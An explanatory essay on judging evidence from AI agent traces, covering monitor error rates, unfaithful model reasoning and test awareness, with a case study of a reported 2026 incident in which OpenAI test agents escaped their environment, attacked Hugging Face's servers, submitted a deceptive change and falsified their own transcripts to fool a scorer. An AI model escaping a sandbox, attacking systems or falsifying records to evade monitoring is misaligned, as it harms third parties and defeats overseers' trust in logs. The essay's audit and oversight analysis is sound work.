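Even if the shop's log is unaltered and agrees with the payment company's ledger on every refund, it may be poor evidence on the question a reviewer wants to answer. The log could prove that the assistant refunded £400 without showing why, or how often the assistant makes such refunds. Some records contain too little information to count as evidence on a given question, and those that do count differ greatly in how much they should change a reviewer's mind.

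### The minimum for a usable trace

Before relying on a trace, a reviewer should be able to establish:

- which system produced it, including the model version, instructions and tools in force at the time;
- who or what wrote it;
- the full inputs and results, including what each tool returned;
- the order of events;
- how somebody came to select this trace and not another.

If a trace doesn't record the version, the shop can reply that it has since changed the instructions. If the results are missing, a reader can't tell whether a refund was issued or only requested. The order of events matters because a manager's approval counts for little if it came after the money had gone. How the trace was selected is the easiest condition to forget. If the shop's lawyers picked one trace out of 10,000, it shows that the assistant can behave well, but not how often it does.

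*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests what happens when a reviewer accepts a record simply because it exists. Its 64 synthetic cases are drawn from eight kinds of record, such as reasoning traces, signed permissions and firewall logs. Each case concerns one decision, and the record has to establish who acted, on whose authority, what the system requested and did, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data and resources it touched, which versions were in force, and how firmly anyone can verify the rest. Eight cases are complete. In the other 56, a program removed or corrupted something, such as the applicable policy or the chain of authority.

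A rule that required only a trace accepted 56 of the 64 cases, including 48 (75% of the set) that lacked something necessary. A rule that looked for a ledger, such as a signed or hash-chained record, wrongly accepted 32. Two stricter rules accepted only the complete cases. Solozobov's scorer, which checks each property separately, did too, but it got only 56% of the individual property judgements right. These percentages depend on how many defective cases Solozobov built, so they are not estimates of how often real records are incomplete.

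The method behind the benchmark comes from *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026). The reviewer judges whether the evidence is sufficient separately for each question and each property, and reports any gap instead of filling it with a plausible story. The same trace can therefore be sufficient to show who sent a refund but not whether the shop's policy allowed it.

### Screenshots, news reports and monitors' labels

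A customer's screenshot of the assistant promising a refund fails most of the conditions. It omits the instructions and the tool calls, and the customer chose which part of the conversation to capture and may have edited the image. It is most useful as a lead, because its time and wording help a reviewer find the full trace. If the shop's own log contains the same words, together they are strong evidence of what the assistant told the customer, because the customer and the shop have opposite interests.

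News reports are even less direct evidence. Journalists choose cases because they are unusual, and they rely on people and documents that a reviewer should consult directly. A news report can establish that a company admitted something on a certain date, but it seldom includes the system's inputs and results.

A monitor, which is a model or rule that reads traces and flags suspected problems, produces labels such as "verified" or "policy breach". *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) examines how well such labels fit the traces. In the study, agents solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave a wrong result 15% of the time. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent carried on with 6 without mentioning the error or repeating the calculation. The automatic labels recorded that the agent had recovered from the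 fault and had not verified the result. Both labels were correct under their rules, but they did not show that the agent had replaced the calculator's answer without saying so.

The "verified" label was the least reliable. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%, which sounds respectable. But the reviewer found no verification in 75 of the 81, so a detector that never reported any would have agreed more often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

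κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa for the "verified" label was 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector had counted a repeated calculator call as a check when it wasn't one, for example because the agent was stuck in a loop. Two other annotators, who labelled a random sample without seeing the automatic labels, agreed with each other no better, so part of the problem is that "verified" is hard to judge.

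*AgentLTL* (2026) gives a starker example. A model and a fixed rule each judged whether the evidence in each of 1,917 traces supported the agent's answer, and they agreed on 77.6% of the traces. The model found support in 6.4% of them and the rule in 20.9%. Random judgments at those rates would agree about 75.4% of the time, so kappa was only 0.09.

Adeniji and colleagues recommend that every label come with the passage that supports it, notes on whether the detector's question applied to the run and whether something cut the run short, and any human correction. Interrupted runs can distort results badly. On a set of chemistry questions, one model scored 52% when they counted every run and 97% when they left out runs that the server had mishandled.

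### What a model writes about its own reasons

After an assistant issues a mistaken refund, a manager may ask it why. The model then generates an explanation from the conversation. This explanation is not a record of what happened inside the model when it issued the refund, so a reviewer should treat it as a hypothesis and test it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their program looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, runs it again many times and measures the change. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names were therefore very probably part of the cause, whatever explanation Gemma might have given. If the shop's assistant claims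 that it paid £400 because the customer mentioned a lawyer, the shop can test the claim by deleting the mention and rerunning the conversation many times.

A full investigation costs about one or two dollars but requires access to the same model and a safe copy of its tools. Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help an investigator predict what an edit would do. They regard many of their program's written explanations as probably incomplete or partly wrong, and rely only on the measured outcomes.

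Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it can also leave out the real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Models usually chose that answer, wrote a justification for it and almost never mentioned its influence. Newer reasoning models do somewhat better, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that they mention relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

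These experiments mostly concern questions that a model can answer without writing out intermediate steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. The same review describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. A reviewer can therefore give more weight to reasoning behind a difficult calculation than to reasoning behind a simple yes-or-no answer.

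Reasoning can also look responsible while the model departs from its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied tasks that required models to stay faithful to a source text. In 65% of one Claude model's reasoning chains, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then produced an unfaithful output. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. A monitor that saw only Claude's reasoning might approve of it, because the fault is visible only when the reasoning is compared with the original instruction. But models that explicitly reasoned towards faithfulness almost always produced faithful outputs. A stated plan that matches the action is therefore useful evidence, while the fact that a model's reasoning doesn't mention a motive is weak evidence that the motive was absent.

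### Transcripts from tests

A transcript from a test can meet every condition for a usable trace and still be a poor guide to deployment, because the model may have recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked them which were which. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's closed models the newest scored highest.

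This measures what models can do when asked, not whether they notice a test unprompted and then behave differently. Li and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on awareness, since models without a reasoning stage mention being tested less than 1% of the time. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested shifted its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. It cites another in which adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

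Good behaviour in a test the system can recognise is weaker evidence about deployment than the same behaviour in live traffic. Bad behaviour in a test shows that the system can behave that way, although it may have treated the situation as having no real consequences.

A test may also be easier than the real task. In experiments by Adeniji and colleagues, three models reran between 41% and 70% of the faulty calculations in the arithmetic problems. No model reran any in the chemistry task, where a model could not easily redo the calculation without a tool. A shop that saw its assistant check small sums in testing would therefore have little reason to expect it to check figures from an outside database as reliably.

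### From evidence to odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to express how much a piece of evidence should change an opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

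Shop A marks a refund "success" once the payment company accepts the order. Of the 1,000 refunds it ordered, 930 reached the customer and 70 did not, so the prior odds that a given customer received the money are 930 to 70. The log marks all 930 paid refunds "success", but also 50 of the 70 unpaid ones. The likelihood ratio of "success" is therefore 1 divided by 50/70, or 1.4, which raises the probability of payment only from 93% to about 95%. The entry is almost useless as evidence of payment at shop A, but it would be nearly conclusive at shop B, where "success" means that the money arrived.

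Reviewers can weigh omissions from written reasoning in the same way. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 20% of the cases where it used the hint, and never otherwise. An omission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. A reviewer who began with even odds that the model had used the hint should still put the probability at about 44%.

A reviewer may multiply several ratios together only if each account adds something that the others do not already imply. In the kettle case, the provider's copy of the payment result repeats what the harness sent, so once the reviewer has the shop's trace, the copy has a ratio of 1 on whether the money arrived. The same applies to ten news articles based on one social media post. The payment company's ledger should get its own ratio because the harness did not write it. *Hearsay* found that model readers are bad at noticing when accounts repeat each other, and that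 they overstated how much of the evidence was corroborated.

### Rare harms and false alarms

In a hypothetical set of one million runs, 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
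| Also flagged by an independent check with the same error rates | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Also flagged by a check that repeats 90% of the first one's false alarms | 90 | 8,999 | 1.0% |

More than 99 in 100 of the monitor's flags are false, because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1. This is true even though the monitor is good by most standards and a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 95. An operator that counted all 10,094 flags as incidents would overstate the number of harmful runs about a hundredfold. A person who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to find the 95 real cases.

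An independent second check raises the harmful share to about 47%. A check that makes mostly the same mistakes as the first barely raises it, even if its error rates over all runs are just as good. People often create such a check by accident when they ask one model several times. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took a majority vote of three readings by the same model, which tripled the cost with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 cases of one type of fault, and in 32 of them none of the three readings raised an alarm. Comparing the flagged refunds with the payment company's ledger would be a better second check, because it uses evidence that the monitor has not seen.

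### What it means to find nothing

If a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly drawn traces and finds no violation, they can state with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This follows from the earlier formula for the chance that a sample misses a rare behaviour, (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is 3,000 and the true rate p is about 0.001. For n clean traces, the 95% upper bound is approximately 3/n.

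A service with a million runs a month could have up to 1,000 violations in that time and still be within this bound. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 clean traces. The calculation does not apply if the shop chose the 3,000 traces itself.

The bound also covers only violations that the trace would show and the reader would notice. If the traces omit refund amounts, the reader cannot find a refund over £50 in any of the 3,000. If the reader spots only half of the visible violations, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. Missing traces can matter more than either. If 1% of runs left no trace, and these were the runs that went wrong, the true rate could be ten times the bound.

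### Correcting a rate for the monitor's mistakes

An operator that knows its monitor's error rates can estimate how common a problem is without deciding which flags are real. Let Se (sensitivity) be the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and Sp (specificity) the share of harmless runs that it leaves alone. If the true rate is r, the flagged rate p combines real catches and false alarms:

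p = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives:

r = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With sensitivity at 95%, specificity at 99% and 6% of runs flagged, the estimated share of runs with the problem is 0.05 / 0.94, or about 5.3%. This works well because the problem is common compared with the false alarms.

For the million runs, the flagged rate was 1.0094%, and the formula correctly returns 1 in 10,000. But if the operator had measured specificity as 99.1% instead of 99%, the estimate would be about 1 in 860, nearly twelve times too high. At 98.9%, it would be below zero, which is impossible. No operator is likely to know its false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point. For rare harms, checking a random sample of the flags against other evidence will usually give a better estimate of how many are real. Finding the harms the monitor missed requires a separate search of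 the runs it did not flag.

### How accurately models read traces

The error rates above were assumptions, and measured ones are often much worse. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 traces from research and software agents, in which human experts marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both the step where an error occurred and its type. Many traces were too long for some models to read.

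Madvil, Dym and colleagues at the company Deepchecks repeated the test with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 15% on the research traces and 1% on the longer software traces when it was given a whole trace at once. When the same model judged each step separately within the company's own framework, which added some checks on the whole run, the scores rose to 62% and 64% respectively.

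The joint measure counts only errors that a model reported, so it does not show how many the model missed. Madvil and colleagues also found faults in the human labels. For example, when an agent sent a malformed command to a tool, the experts sometimes placed the error at the model's step and sometimes at the tool's.

Models can fail even at deciding whether a run went wrong, which is easier than locating the fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five models on telling agents' false claims of success from true ones. No combination of model and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, whether or not those actions had changed anything.

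Mohammadi's experiment is close to the kettle case. A program handled customers' refund requests correctly 100 times, and another program then inserted single faults to make 300 faulty runs. They included refunds without the required check, refunds of the wrong amount, and replies with an invented promise. Because Mohammadi also measured how often each reader flagged the correct runs, a rough likelihood ratio for a flag follows directly:

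| Reader | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and the final reply | 61% | 33% | About 1.9 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0 of 100 | At least about 24 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | About 1 |

The smaller model caught nearly every fault because it flagged nearly every run, so its flags carry no weight. The first reader's figures are also misleading, though less obviously. In 200 of the faulty runs, the fault did not change the final reply, so this reader received the same text as for the correct version. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, and those flags reflect only its general tendency to flag runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends comparing each faulty run with its own correct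 original.

The second reader is far better, but 100 correct runs are too few to certify it. It raised no false alarms in those runs, but Mohammadi's two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs up to 3.6%. If 5% of live runs were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of its flags could be real. It also caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, 8 of which used one particular sentence. It passed a reply that claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace.

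Inserted faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. When Mohammadi let a model handle 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, and in a later test the step-by-step reader flagged only 6 of them. Operators should therefore measure a monitor's error rates on faults from their own traffic before using those rates in any of these formulas.

### Grading a cause

Even if every refund in the log is real, a reviewer may disagree with the shop about what caused the overpayments. Drug regulators face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many use the WHO-UMC scale, from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which sorts individual cases into four ordered grades and two categories for cases that nobody can yet grade. The assessor considers whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could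 explain the reaction, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and sometimes whether the reaction returned when the patient took it again.

There appears to be no standard version for AI systems, but the criteria are easy to apply to them. Suppose the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions and then discovers several overpayments. The right-hand column illustrates how a reviewer might grade the evidence that the new instructions caused them.

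| Grade | Main criteria for a drug | Possible equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, it recedes on withdrawal and, if necessary, returns on a second exposure | Overpayments began after the change, stop when the shop restores the old instructions, and return in a test copy with the new ones |
| Probable | Timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improves on withdrawal | As above, without the test of putting the new instructions back |
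| Possible | Timing fits, but another illness or drug could explain the reaction | The provider also updated the model that week |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible | The overpayments began before the change |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data, or is examining it | The shop has yet to supply the text of the conversations |
| Unassessable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it | The shop has deleted the text |

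An investigator can rerun a test copy of an assistant 30 times, as Karvonen and colleagues did with edited prompts, whereas doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again. A single rerun is not enough, because answers can vary between identical runs. Adeniji and colleagues ran 432 questions twice through one model under identical conditions, with the randomness setting at zero, and 8% of the answers changed between right and wrong. The investigator also needs the original model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

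### Numbers or grades

Critics object that numerical weights give a false impression of precision. For example, *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores a trace on ten measures and combines these into a trust score from 0 to 100. One model received 95.1 and another 80.6. However, the researchers have not yet calibrated the default weights, and the model that scored all the traces was one of the five under test.

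The scoring rule can also exaggerate small differences. To stop nine good scores from hiding a severe failure, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if the security score is 29.9 or lower. An agent with full marks on everything else would therefore receive 30 with a security score of 29.9, and 94.4 with a security score of 30. The cap has a sensible purpose, but a buyer comparing these totals would think the agents very different.

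Ordered grades avoid some of this. A reviewer who writes "probable" has to show that the case meets stated criteria, any of which an opponent can dispute, while a score of "73%" may rest only on a feeling. The drug scale also separates "unlikely" from "unassessable". With a single score, a reviewer can give the same middling value to a case with well-documented reasons for doubt and a case with no evidence at all.

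Grades work less well when evidence has to be combined, because there is no rule for adding two "possible" findings together. A reviewer who has only words may also never notice that more than 99% of the flags from a good monitor are false. Grades can also be unreliable, since annotators in the study by Adeniji and colleagues could not agree even on a yes-or-no label. Anyone who adopts a scale for AI incidents should have several people grade the same cases independently and publish their kappa.

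Numbers are therefore justified where someone has measured error rates on similar traces, and they should include a confidence interval. Grades suit questions of cause and intent, where no such measurements exist. For the overpayments, a reviewer might grade the new instructions a "probable" cause. The reviewer might also report separately that the monitor that found the cases raised no false alarms in 100 correct test runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

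## Investigating from traces: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In August 2026, three outside researchers had to judge a large set of traces from one incident. The month before, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent was supposed to work alone to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

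None of these agents was serving customers. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual cybersecurity filters switched off. OpenAI later found that the harness and instructions from its commercial products can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often deployed agents misbehave. It is more useful as a case study in handling evidence, although the investigators had fuller records than most reviewers could expect, because OpenAI ran the model, the harness and the test, and had no customer conversations to protect.

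### How the sample grew

One of the investigators' two main sources was a copy of the shared store, where agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. The copy held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with a prefix that the agents used for messages. Most of these 1.2 million were fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together. An OpenAI researcher helped them check the other 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

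The other source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each a trace of one agent's actions and written reasoning during a run. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They planned one visit to OpenAI's offices but made three, and the transcripts changed between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Searches for signs of the intrusion |
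| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | As above |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, partly overlapping | Every ExploitGym run from 7–13 July that contained the message board's address and prefix |

Searching transcripts for signs of intrusion mostly finds agents that took part in it. Their transcripts can show how the attack worked, but not what share of the agents on the board joined it. The search may also miss agents that organised the work without touching Hugging Face's servers.

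During the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found them for six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

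On 3 August, the investigators had proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because assembling the rest would take substantial time. Once both sides had measured the gap, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied the 1,196 transcripts. They discovered only on that third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

### Tracing messages to their authors

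The investigators repeated the test on the larger set. They sampled 100 messages from 7–13 July, leaving out files, and had AI analysts search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The analysts found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Most of those six came from transcripts that ended too early or had lost a stretch when the agent's container, its isolated working environment, was reset. One message had no identifiable author. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so it may count one message twice.)

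Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there. The second figure is imprecise because it rests on 93 successes in a sample of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%.

The test starts from the messages, so it can reveal a missing transcript but not a message deleted before OpenAI copied the store on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the store by 19 July, which probably made deletion feasible. The investigators found failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from those last days. Agents also communicated outside this part of the store, which OpenAI estimated held at least 95% of the messages they exchanged through the package system. The investigators did not check that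 estimate carefully.

A separate calculation of the activity lost to resets gave 7.5%. The investigators lowered this to 3–4%, which agrees better with the tracing test. OpenAI redacted their reasons as commercially sensitive, so readers cannot judge whether the correction was sound.

### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a web server, and assumed the steps between those points were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 12:00 at step 100 and 12:10 at step 120, step 110 would be assigned 12:05.

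To test the method, they repeatedly hid one known time and predicted it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually has a close neighbour.

The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. They had already found times for ten of these in the transcript, and those times were accurate to within seconds. For the other ten, which fell between known times, their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Twenty checks cannot rule out rare large errors, and the investigators expect some times to be off by hours, mainly near the start or end of a run or where known times are sparse.

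The method can show that agents found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and first ran their own commands on its servers on 11 July. It is much less reliable for showing which of two agents made a discovery first. It dated one apparent falsification to before the message board existed. The investigators suspect that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry was not a falsification.

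### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified, so the transcripts no longer matched what had happened on the machine. According to their written reasoning, the agents had inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about falsifying transcripts was always about fooling this scorer, never people.

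All the falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to recognise. They found no case in which an agent had rewritten earlier entries. But 7% is probably too low, because the search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. An earlier search for deception had missed all the successful falsifications.

Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out subtler falsification, which would be designed to escape notice. They argue that agents would have had to progress a long way from these crude tests to undetectable forgery, and that the searches should have found some attempts of intermediate quality. This is a reasonable argument against widespread forgery, but it is less reassuring about a few isolated cases, because the searches missed even some crude ones.

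OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But the investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record, though neither report explains this. A second logging system that recorded each machine's activity out of the agents' reach could have resolved the discrepancy.

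### AI analysts and their mistakes

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The investigators had six days on site and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

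The analysts made serious mistakes. One left a lot of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

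The investigators searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real. For three of the other searches, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis.

They checked the work by reading selected passages, testing samples of the classifications and rewording their instructions when the results were poor. The tracing and timing tests also let them check some of the work against other records. But AI analysts had chosen most of the passages that people read, so if the analysts overlooked an important passage, people might never have seen it.

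Another problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the transcripts, had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have detected any. Giving a sample of the same transcripts to another developer's model would have been a useful check.

Hugging Face did use another developer's model for its own inquiry, but for a different reason. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. The METR and Redwood team had similar trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI switched them off for the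 inquiry.

### The terms of access

Shortly before the inquiry began, METR published a list of requirements for a thorough investigation of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list. The inquiry only partly met these requirements.

| What METR said investigators need | What this inquiry had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
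| Complete transcripts or environments | Most of the relevant transcripts for one week, with no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had cut off access to the internal model, even for its own researchers. That is a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under changed conditions to test possible causes.

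The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded similar message boards that had appeared during training since May, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

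The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that moving to a new copy of the package store that day had erased the earlier messages. But OpenAI also reports that it preserved the storage of the old, compromised copy. Some of the earlier messages may therefore still exist, although nobody outside the company has examined them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They were free to describe the general terms of the arrangement, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out.

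### How independent it was

Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms was not truly independent. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the data, held the right to redact and could decline to invite the same people next time. It could also take credit for outside scrutiny without facing the kind that follows an air crash, where investigators do not need the airline's permission to publish. Some thought the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they learned that agents had begun to cooperate before the main period under study.

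Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but they say METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They were aware that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their conclusions. They add that OpenAI was forthcoming, twice gave them additional data, and set a good precedent by admitting outsiders while its own investigation was under way.

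Their findings give this reply some support. They published the evidence of falsified transcripts and the weaknesses of their own data, neither of which obviously helped OpenAI. The critics have a stronger case about the choice of questions. By agreement, the inquiry did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether it responded quickly enough, the matters on which the company had most to lose. Readers depend largely on OpenAI's own account for those.

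### Three reconstructions of one attack

Hugging Face, the target, reconstructed the attack in a technical timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary. While stopping the intrusion, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base. It then matched these with logs from its own platform.

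This record and OpenAI's transcripts agree on the main dates. Hugging Face's list of actions begins early on 9 July, and the transcripts show agents gaining control of the outside machine that morning. Both sources indicate that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. The agreement is stronger evidence because different companies held the two sets of records.

On other points, the published accounts rely partly on one another. All three describe the escape from the test environment, but they are not three separate confirmations of it. Hugging Face's summary cites OpenAI's disclosure for the escape. The METR and Redwood team took some technical details from both companies, and OpenAI's report drew in part on the team's work.

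The accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Downloading test material fits either explanation, so we can't tell from the actions alone which is right. Written reasoning can mislead too, but other evidence supports Wijk and colleagues' conclusion. The investigators told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could already generate the answer to any task before they attacked. They therefore had little reason to steal answers, but they still expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, which gave them a reason to learn how it worked.

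The published reports also differ in how much an outsider can check. Forlini notes that Hugging Face included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report contained no code and left out the instructions given to the agents and the examples of their messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference.

Hugging Face could not identify the attacker from its logs. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible, and OpenAI did not know that its own agents were involved. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its systems, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging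 Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These shared identifiers linked the two companies' logs, which neither could have fully interpreted alone.

OpenAI had held relevant records for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. According to OpenAI, one internal team saw agents using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents overloaded the store on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and fixed the flaw it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, before the managers responsible for detecting and handling incidents understood that the agents were communicating.

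## From a claim about a system to a verdict on the records

OpenAI states that no tampering reached the logs its graders and monitors see. This may be true, but a reviewer cannot tell from it which records to ask for. Many claims that operators make about their agents have the same problem.

The claim "Our agent is safe" doesn't specify which rule the agent must follow or for how long, so a critic with one harmful trace and an operator with 10,000 harmless ones could both regard the matter as settled. "Every action is logged" is also ambiguous, because an action could be anything the model requests or only what the harness carries out. SWE-agent's logs omitted tool calls that it had rejected, which would make the claim false under the first definition but not the second. A reviewer who has only the log cannot test the claim under either definition.

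### Four things to fix in advance

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before the check begins:

- the policy, with its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

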